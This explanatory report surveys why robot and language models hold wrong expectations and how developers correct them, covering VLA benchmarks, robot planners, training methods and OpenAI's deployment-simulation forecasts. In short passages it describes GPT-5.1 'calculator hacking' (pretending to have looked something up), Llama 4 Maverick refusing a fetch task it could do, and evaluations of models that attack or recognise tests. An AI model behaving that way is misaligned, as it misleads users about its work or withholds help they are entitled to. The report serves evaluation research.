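The paper's summary describes scores falling from 95% to below 30% under "modest perturbations". That fits π0, but OpenVLA-OFT did better with the camera changes, and π0.5 did much better with changes to both the camera and the arm. Some of the changes were also large, with the camera moved up to twice as far away. The results still show that a high score on the original tasks is a poor guide to how a VLA will cope when someone moves the camera.

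Rewording the instructions had little effect on OpenVLA-OFT mainly because the model ignored them. Fei and colleagues removed the instruction altogether, and on one group of tasks the model did almost as well as before. When they replaced "pick up the alphabet soup" with "pick up the tomato sauce" in the same scene, success fell nearly to zero, and the model tended to go for the soup.

Behaviour cloning can easily produce a model that ignores its instructions. If a certain arrangement of objects always comes with the same instruction in the training data, the model can predict the movement from the image alone, so training doesn't teach it to use the instruction.

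Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, found similar behaviour in three VLAs. They point out that LIBERO's test tasks are the same as its training tasks, except that the objects are shifted by distances too small to see. When they removed the bottle of salad dressing that the robot was supposed to pick up, the arm still reached for the bottle's usual place and closed on nothing. When they replaced the instruction with random letters, the arm picked up the salad dressing anyway.

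Some success rates fell from over 90% to zero when the researchers moved objects or changed the task. The exception was π0.5, which still succeeded 38% of the time in one group of tasks with moved objects, while the other two models always failed. Objects had to be moved about twice as far for π0.5 to fail completely as for the other models. Models sometimes failed to combine tasks they had learned. One could put a bowl on the stove and turn the stove on, but failed when told to do both in a single instruction.

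Zhou and colleagues describe this as memorization rather than real understanding. The empty grasp supports that description well. The π0.5 results suggest that a larger model trained on more varied data has this problem to a lesser degree.

### Where the fault lies

A robot that fails after someone moves the camera may still have learned how to do the task. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think* that the fault is usually in how the model represents space. A vision-language-action (VLA) model first turns each image into many lists of numbers, which a later part of the model uses to choose movements. Moving the camera shifts those numbers, so the later part receives a distorted description of the scene.

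To test this, Li and colleagues left the rest of π0.5 alone and only rescaled and shifted the numbers from the image:

new value = (1 + γ) × old value + β

γ and β stay the same for every image. Learning them took one demonstration per task and adjusted about 4,000 numbers in a model with billions. With new camera positions, the success rate rose from 48.5% to 87.1%. Such a small change could hardly have taught the tasks, so the model must already have had most of that ability. The fix still needs a demonstration from the new position, and it does not explain why a robot would ignore its instructions.

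Tsagkas and colleagues studied how instructions reach the part of a VLA that chooses movements. They trained models on a real robot arm with pairs of objects and actions, such as rotating a carrot and moving a banana back by 5 centimetres, using 16 demonstrations of each. When they swapped the pairs and asked the robot to rotate the banana, π0.5 went to the banana but usually moved it back. It scored 95.8% on the original pairs and 38.2% on the swapped ones, with partial credit for choosing the correct object.

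So π0.5 was using the instruction to identify the object, but it had also learned that a banana is something to move back. The researchers built a model that receives the object's location and the name of the action separately. They hid the detailed image information in half of the training examples so that the model could not rely on the object's appearance. This model scored 91.7% on the swapped pairs.

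In a simulated test that gave the new design the objects' true locations, moving the camera cut its success rate from 88.6% to 9.8%. Changing the instructions did not reduce its success rate, partly because a planner had already turned each instruction into a standard command. The change that made the robot follow instructions did not help it cope with a new viewpoint, so failing to follow instructions and failing when the viewpoint changes are probably separate faults.

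More varied robot data helped with some faults much more than others. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on over 20,000 additional recordings with varied scenes. Its success rate with a moved camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but with a different starting position for the arm it rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%.

The arm reached for the missing salad dressing because the model controlling it relied more on where the bottle usually was than on what the camera showed. The model very probably learned that location from the robot recordings, which repeatedly showed the bottle in one place, so better text would not have helped.

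### Failures that come from text

If a robot fails because its planner expects the wrong thing, telling the planner the relevant fact may fix the problem. During early testing for Butter-Bench, the language model tried to send the robot down a flight of stairs. Once the researchers told the model it was controlling a wheeled robot, it began to avoid stairs. Most writing about getting around a building is about people, who can use stairs, so the model may well have learned from text to expect that the robot could too. This is only an anecdote, and Sharrock and colleagues do not report how often it happened.

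The robot was still unsafe when the model had information about its wheels. The model often failed to distinguish stairs from ramps. When it drove the robot closer to some stairs to photograph them and warn the researchers, it controlled the robot's movements poorly and sent it over the edge. The same fall could have happened because the model expected the robot to be able to use the stairs, failed to recognize them or misjudged the distance, and someone who saw only the robot at the bottom could not tell which.

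Telling a model about its body does not always work either. Llama 4 Maverick was told in its prompt that the robot had no arms but could carry things people put on its tray. It still sometimes refused to fetch butter because it had no arms.

Other failures came more clearly from training text. The benchmark is named after a scene in the cartoon *Rick and Morty* in which a robot asks its purpose and learns that it passes butter. When the researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the prompt "pass the butter", it replied with the robot's lines instead of doing the task. In another early test, Claude Sonnet 3.5 wrote pages of mock crisis reports when the charging dock stopped working. One included "I'm afraid I can't do that, Dave", a line spoken by the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The researchers could not reproduce this with newer models.

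In Project Fetch, Opus 4.7 chose an old algorithm for detecting the ball, possibly because most of its training text predated better algorithms. It worked around the problem, but the choice probably made one of its runs much slower.

### Failures of sight and position

Many of the planners' other mistakes had more to do with seeing and keeping track of position. In Butter-Bench, Claude Opus 4.1 correctly identified one bag as the likely one to hold the butter and turned to get a better view. It turned too far, then too far back the other way, lost track of where it was, and gave up without giving an answer.

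Berman and colleagues found similar problems with a real robot dog. Claude Opus 4.6 identified a small rubbish bin but classified it as out of the way because it appeared to the left of a mark at the centre of the image. The bin was directly in front of the robot, which caught a leg in it and dragged it for a couple of metres. Grok 4.1 Fast detected its target's reflection in a glass door and steered the robot towards the door until someone stopped it. No model completed a loop of the office corridors.

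Small pieces of information about position helped a lot. One tool let models move a cursor over the image from the robot arm's camera and find out which object was under it and how far away that object was. With this tool, Mythos Preview's success on a set of ten tasks rose from 6% to 32%. Adding a compass heading to the robot dog's images improved navigation for every model. Full depth maps made little difference, even though they contain more information than the cursor tool provides, so the models seem to have needed the information in a form they could use.

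The researchers also replaced the camera images with descriptions written by another model. Older Claude models did better with the descriptions, so much of their problem was getting spatial detail out of images. Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 did slightly worse with the descriptions, which suggests they could already get more from the images than the descriptions contained.

Newer models also seem to have improved more by correcting themselves than by starting with better expectations. On tasks such as balancing a pendulum, most models' first attempts were about equally good, and the newer models did better on later ones. Mythos Preview was an exception, since many of its first attempts at the pendulum were stronger. A few practice runs helped models plan a route through a simple L-shaped corridor, but neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 succeeded on a harder course, even after 20.

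### Robot models in late 2026

Newer robot systems still separate planning from movement. In July 2026, Google released Gemini Robotics ER 2, a planner that can pass instructions to any VLA. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) describes the planner as a version of the general-purpose model Gemini 3.5 Flash with additional training data on reasoning about physical tasks.

It is unclear how much such training helps. In Butter-Bench, the earlier planner Gemini Robotics ER 1.5 scored 27%, lower than the general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Pro. But ER 1.5 may have been built on a smaller model, and three of its failures came from asking too many questions. With 30 runs per model, chance could also explain part of the difference.

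ER 2 uses continuous video to track how far a task has got. This addresses one of the main gaps between software and the physical world, which is knowing whether an action has worked. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that ER 2 identified which fifth of a task a video frame belonged to 57.4% of the time, where guessing would give 20%. It was better at finding important moments, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3% accuracy. Its average error there was about a second, which could still be enough to spill the coffee.

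Other robots also have trouble stopping at the right time. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control* reports that small open models could navigate a drone well but failed to end tasks properly or follow the required command format.

The VLAs released alongside ER 2 can do more than earlier ones. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a VLA that controls an entire humanoid robot, which can walk to a table, pick up a watering can and put it on a low shelf. A smaller VLA can adapt to a new two-armed robot with a few hours of data, typically fewer than 200 examples, which would make scarce robot data less of an obstacle. Parada acknowledges that the robots still need to move faster.

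Google also introduced a test of whether a planner can predict that a task is impossible and ask a person for help when unsure. SayCan relied on a separate model of each robot's skills to judge whether a task was possible, while the new test measures whether the planner can judge this itself. Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 stops a humanoid when someone comes near and resumes once the area is clear. Google DeepMind currently tells users not to rely on ER 2 for safety-critical work, such as in healthcare or transport.

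## How wrong expectations are corrected

Developers can correct a model's wrong expectations by putting better information in its input, changing the data it trains on, or letting it act and learn from the results. For example, telling a planner that its robot has wheels can keep the robot away from stairs, but a robot arm that reaches for a bottle that isn't there needs different training. Some of these methods mainly change what a model states, and others change what it does.

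### Better information in the input

The easiest correction is to put the missing fact, such as today's date, in the prompt. A model will usually repeat the year given there, but it may still use verb tenses that fit an earlier year.

Nobody can list every useful fact in advance, so developers also use *retrieval*. A program searches the web or a set of documents for passages related to the user's question and adds the closest matches to the prompt. Once Gemini 3 could look things up, it began treating the year as 2025. But retrieval does harm when the document is wrong, because models often repeat false sentences from their input. It also helps little if the model treats a true document as fiction.

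A model with a search tool may also fail to search. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al.) describes a habit of GPT-5.1 called calculator hacking, in which the model used its browser tool to do arithmetic, then behaved as if it had looked something up.

The same OpenAI researchers measured how much detailed information about a situation can improve a model's predictions. They had GPT-5.4 predict what a coding agent's tools would return, such as the output of a command. A judge, also based on GPT-5.4, was given two versions of the end of a session, one real and one simulated with the predicted tool results, and had to pick the real one. At first it mistook the simulated version for the real one 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the predicting model the original session, a matching copy of the code, a database of past tool results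 and read-only access to online services. With these, the judge picked the simulated version 49.5% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing.

Part of this gain came from letting the model run some commands on the copied code and return the real output instead of predicting it. The judge and the simulator may also have shared blind spots, since both used the same model.

An accurate description can correct a model's answers without changing its actions. This happened with Mythos 5 in the UK AI Security Institute's experiments, where an explicit instruction not to attack was much more effective at preventing attacks than information about who would be harmed. A prompt for an agent should therefore state what the agent is allowed to do as well as the facts of its situation.

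### Different training data

Changing the training data has a more lasting effect than adding information to a prompt. Developers can filter out documents that teach an unwanted pattern. Removing most text about AI from pretraining reduced one model's misaligned choices. But a filter removes only what it can detect. Deleting the fine-tuning examples that mentioned dates hardly reduced Gemini's doubt about the year, while replacing the responses in those examples with better ones worked.

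Developers can also update a model by training it on newer text. In OLMo 2, newer pretraining text changed the year implied by the model's verb tenses, but fine-tuning examples determined the year it stated. An update can therefore correct one sign of an expectation and miss another. The correction also starts to go out of date as soon as training ends.

If there is too little text on a subject, a language model can write more. Training on these synthetic documents can give a model beliefs that survive objections better than beliefs from a prompt, but this works for false claims as well as true ones. It can also change what a model says more than what it does, as happened with some of Google DeepMind's documents about Gemini's good traits.

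According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, reinforcement learning pioneer Richard Sutton and Khurram Javed call synthetic data "a big mistake" and want agents to learn continuously from their own experience.

### The argument for learning from experience

Silver and Sutton (2025) argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that a model trained to imitate people will inherit their mistakes. A model that learned to reason from people 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one that learned from people 300 years ago might have used Newton's mechanics. People got beyond these views by making predictions, running experiments and changing their theories when the results contradicted them. Silver and Sutton want agents to do the same, learning mostly from the consequences of their own actions.

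They also want those consequences to determine the score. If an expert rates a cake recipe by reading it, a model learns what the expert expects to taste good. If someone eats the cake and reports how it tasted, the model can discover a good recipe that the expert would have rejected.

One example is AlphaProof, which proves theorems in a formal language so that a computer can check the proofs. It started with about 100,000 proofs by human mathematicians, then generated 100 million more by interacting with the proof checker.

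Those first 100,000 proofs also illustrate the main reply to Silver and Sutton, which is that human text makes learning from experience feasible. RL can reinforce a success only after the model has had one. Suppose a task requires ten correct choices in a row, with 20 options each time. An agent that chooses at random succeeds about once in 10 trillion attempts (20¹⁰). If training on text has raised its chance of making each correct choice to ½, it succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts (2¹⁰).

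In an essay that MarketNews reposted, Andrej Karpathy calls pretraining "our crappy evolution" because internet documents give a model a rough substitute for the abilities animals get from evolution. RLHF Book's *Lecture 5* notes that training models to reason with RL seems to have become practical only around 2024, when base models were good enough.

Text can also help a system apply its experience to new tasks. Szot, Schwarzer and colleagues connected a language model to camera images and actions and trained the system with reinforcement learning, leaving the language model's weights unchanged. The system succeeded on 42% of 1,000 new tasks, 1.7 times the rate of the systems they compared it with.

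Silver and Sutton accept that human data gave models their wide range of abilities, so the disagreement is largely about how much imitation can achieve. A poor starting point can also limit what a system learns from experience, as it did in the games with locked chests.

Reinforcement learning (RL) corrects a model's expectations only where someone can score the results. In an April 2026 post quoted by Willison (2026), Karpathy attributes the dramatic progress of coding agents partly to tests that pass or fail, and notes that writing is much harder to judge. RL on programming tasks also does not correct a model's estimate of how often planes crash.

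### Using text only to start the search

An agent can use knowledge from text to decide what to try first and rely on experience for the final choice. Early systems, such as the one in *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (Du, Watkins and colleagues, 2023), used knowledge from text to guide an agent's exploration. *PriorZero* (Xiong, Pu and colleagues, 2026) also used the agent's experience to correct the language model.

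PriorZero is an agent tested mainly on text adventure games, in which rewards are rare and a player may have over 50 possible actions at each step. It combines a language model with a second network, which learns a world model of the game by playing it. Before each move, the agent searches ahead. It simulates an action, using the world model to predict the result, then simulates another action from there, and returns more often to the actions that seem to lead to good results.

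The search needs initial probabilities to decide which actions to examine first. In the current position, it averages the two sources:

P(action) = ½ × P(action | game network) + ½ × P(action | language model)

The system uses only the game network for every imagined later position. Those positions exist only as lists of numbers inside that network, so the language model has no text to read.

In one game, the agent kept walking north into a closet and coming back out. The game network favoured going north again, while the language model favoured going west, back to the hallway. If the game network gave north 0.7 and west 0.1, and the language model gave north 0.1 and west 0.8, the averages would be 0.40 for north and 0.45 for west, so the search would try west first. It could still reject west if the results seemed poor.

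During training, PriorZero alternates 2,000 updates to the game network with 200 updates to the language model. The language model learns from the game network's estimates of which actions turned out better than expected. Training therefore changes both the language model's expectations about a game and the moves the agent makes.

On 18 tasks in a simple grid world, PriorZero's average score levelled off at 0.82, compared with 0.79 for a similar system without the language model. On one task that combined several subtasks, PriorZero scored 0.96 and the other system learned nothing useful. That task alone adds about 0.05 to PriorZero's average, more than the 0.03 gap between the systems, so PriorZero probably did slightly worse overall on the other 17. It seems to help a lot on a few hard tasks and little or not at all elsewhere.

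The two kinds of training also must happen in the right order. When Xiong and colleagues left the language model unchanged, it helped the agent early on but later limited its performance. When they trained the language model from the start, it learned from a game network that had not yet learned the game, and the agent's performance on *Zork* collapsed. They ran each of these failed versions only once. The adventure games also gave the agent a list of valid actions at every step, which most real situations do not.

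### The cost of exploring

In *Language-based Trial and Error Falls Behind in the Era of Experience*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied games made of symbols and grids, which look very different from ordinary text. They argue that language models do poorly at these games mainly because exploration takes so much computation, whereas earlier work had blamed the mismatch with pretraining. A language model may run billions of parameters to produce each token, choosing from over 30,000 possible tokens when the game allows only a few moves.

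The SCOUT method uses networks with only about 10,000 parameters for early exploration. These networks learn each game by trial and error on an ordinary processor. Software then converts their games into dialogues, and the language model learns to imitate the moves through supervised fine-tuning. Finally, the language model practises the games itself with RL.

The table shows success rates for a language model with 3 billion parameters. The average covers six games, including a small Sudoku and a 2×2×2 Rubik's Cube scrambled with three turns.

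| | Average | Sudoku | Rubik's Cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| RL alone | 0.38 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| After imitating the small networks | 0.73 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| After imitation and RL | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Best type of small network alone | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.91 |

On the Rubik's Cube, RL alone used 24 hours of GPU time, while SCOUT used 9.6 hours plus about ten minutes of exploration on a CPU. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to shorter outputs, because the example games contained no written reasoning.

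These results show that a few good examples can make later practice much more productive. They don't fully separate the two explanations, because the examples both showed the model good moves and made the games familiar. Training on badly played games would help, since it would make the positions familiar without showing the model how to win.

In one experiment that comes close to this, Wang and colleagues stopped training a small network early, when it solved only 34% of the cubes. After imitating this network and then practising with RL, the language model solved 60%, compared with 14% after RL alone. Even mediocre examples gave RL enough successes to build on, which fits the argument about exploration.

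On average, the small networks alone did almost as well as the trained language model, so someone who only wanted to solve these puzzles would hardly need the language model. SCOUT also depends on a fast simulator in which failure does no harm, and such simulators rarely exist for kitchens and offices.

SCOUT changed the model's play more clearly than its explanations. After RL, the model wrote some analysis when solving Sudoku, but in games with short moves its reasoning was sometimes just the move it was about to make.

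### Training models to predict what actions do

Reinforcement learning usually rewards a model for choosing a good action. Developers can also train the model to predict what each action will cause, which ordinary text often leaves out. Alibaba's Qwen Team did this in *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), using more than 10 million recorded interactions with terminals, search engines, websites, phones and other software.

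The model receives the history of a session and the agent's latest action, then predicts the software's response. For example, if the agent runs a Python script, the model may have to work out that the computer will run out of memory and write the resulting error message. Training starts with next-token prediction on recorded sessions. The model then learns to reason before predicting, and reinforcement learning rewards predictions that match the real responses.

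GPT-5.2 graded the predictions against real responses on a scale from 0 to 100. The training raised the larger model's average from 54.7 to 58.7 and the smaller one's from 47.7 to 56.4. GPT-5.4 scored 58.3 without this training. Search results were the hardest to predict, with a top score of 37.8, probably because they depend on facts about a web that keeps changing.

Learning to predict also seems to improve how a model acts. The team used RL to train a model to make single predictions without tools, then tested it as an agent. Its score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, rose from 33.3% to 39.6%. On a test of calling software functions, which the training had not covered, its score rose from 62.3 to 71.3.

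In one of these tasks, the agent had to set up a mailing list, but the mail server kept rejecting messages. Before the training, the agent expected the server to choose a delivery route and then check whether the recipient existed, so it kept changing the routes and ran out of time. Afterwards, it correctly predicted that the server checks the recipient first, and it changed the right setting.

Predictions in the model's reasoning were correct 69.9% of the time before the training and 78.3% afterwards. The team concludes that better predictions caused the better performance. That is plausible, but the training also gave the model practice at reasoning and handling long inputs. A comparison with the same amount of RL on unrelated problems would show how much of the gain came from predicting.

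A model that predicts how software behaves can also simulate it for an agent to practise on. Practice with the large Qwen model as the simulator raised an agent's score on one test of everyday computer tasks from 47.9 to 55.0. After practice with a general-purpose model instead, the score was 47.8.

Even the specialised simulator needed an accurate description of what it was simulating. When it had no detailed instructions, practising in it changed an agent's score on a test involving 32 applications from 32.4% to 31.5%. When the simulator was told how the tools should respond, including which errors to introduce, the score rose to 36.1%.

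Simulation can also create false expectations. If a simulated search engine invents a plausible fact about a real company, the agent may learn it as true. The team avoided this by setting the searches in openly fictional worlds, including one in which 430 people had moved to Mars by 2030. The agent could not answer from memory, so it had to learn to search. Its score on a real search test rose from 34.0 to 50.3, compared with 45.6 for an agent that practised with a live search engine.

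That comparison covered only the first 60 training steps, and the simulator was designed to leave full answers out of its search results. Agents that practised with the simulator learned to open more pages, while those using the live search engine learned to open fewer. The advantage may therefore come as much from harder exercises as from simulation itself.

Small errors can build up in simulated practice too. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which language models predicted the next state of simple text environments with about 99% accuracy. If the errors were independent, only about 60% of 50-step simulations would be free of mistakes. The paper also describes an alternative, in which the language model writes a program that simulates the environment. The program applies the same rules every time, but this works only where someone can state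 the rules precisely.

### Forecasting behaviour before release

Before releasing a new model, developers also need to find out how it will behave. The OpenAI researchers who measured the realism of tool results have a method for this called *deployment simulation*.

To forecast how often a new model will misbehave after release, researchers take real conversations with an earlier model and cut each one off after a message from the user. The new model then writes the next reply. Automated graders count how often the replies contain each kind of misbehaviour, and those rates are the forecast. After release, the researchers apply the same graders to real conversations and compare the results. Williams and colleagues used this method to analyse about 1.3 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations from four GPT-5 models.

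When the rate of a type of misbehaviour changed by at least a factor of 1.5, deployment simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual tests, which reuse prompts that caused misbehaviour in the past, did so in seven.

The forecasts of exact rates for GPT-5.4 were less impressive. They were closer than assuming no change for 11 of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but no better overall. They were closer for eight of the 11 kinds whose rates changed substantially.

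The largest error was for calculator hacking, where the forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find out why, the researchers simulated GPT-5.4 using its own real conversations, so that any remaining error had to come from differences between the simulation and the real system. These differences explained most of the largest errors. Without them, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference in how they generated the replies, which they have since fixed.

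Tool results are harder to reproduce, because a coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that depend on files and online services, or change them. Rebuilding all of these as they were is often impractical, and letting an unreleased model use live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. OpenAI therefore had GPT-5.4 predict the tool results in a separate study of about 120,000 Codex sessions by its own employees.

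Tests that use real conversations are also harder for a model to recognize. When asked to classify conversations, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of the simulated ones and 5.4% of the real ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of the examples from each traditional test.

Researchers outside OpenAI can make forecasts from public conversations instead, but these are less accurate. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44 when they used a public collection from 2023 and 2024, compared with 1.75 when they used recent ChatGPT conversations.

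Neither source is likely to reveal very rare failures. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. If a new model comes with new tools, it may also fail in ways that no earlier conversation would trigger.
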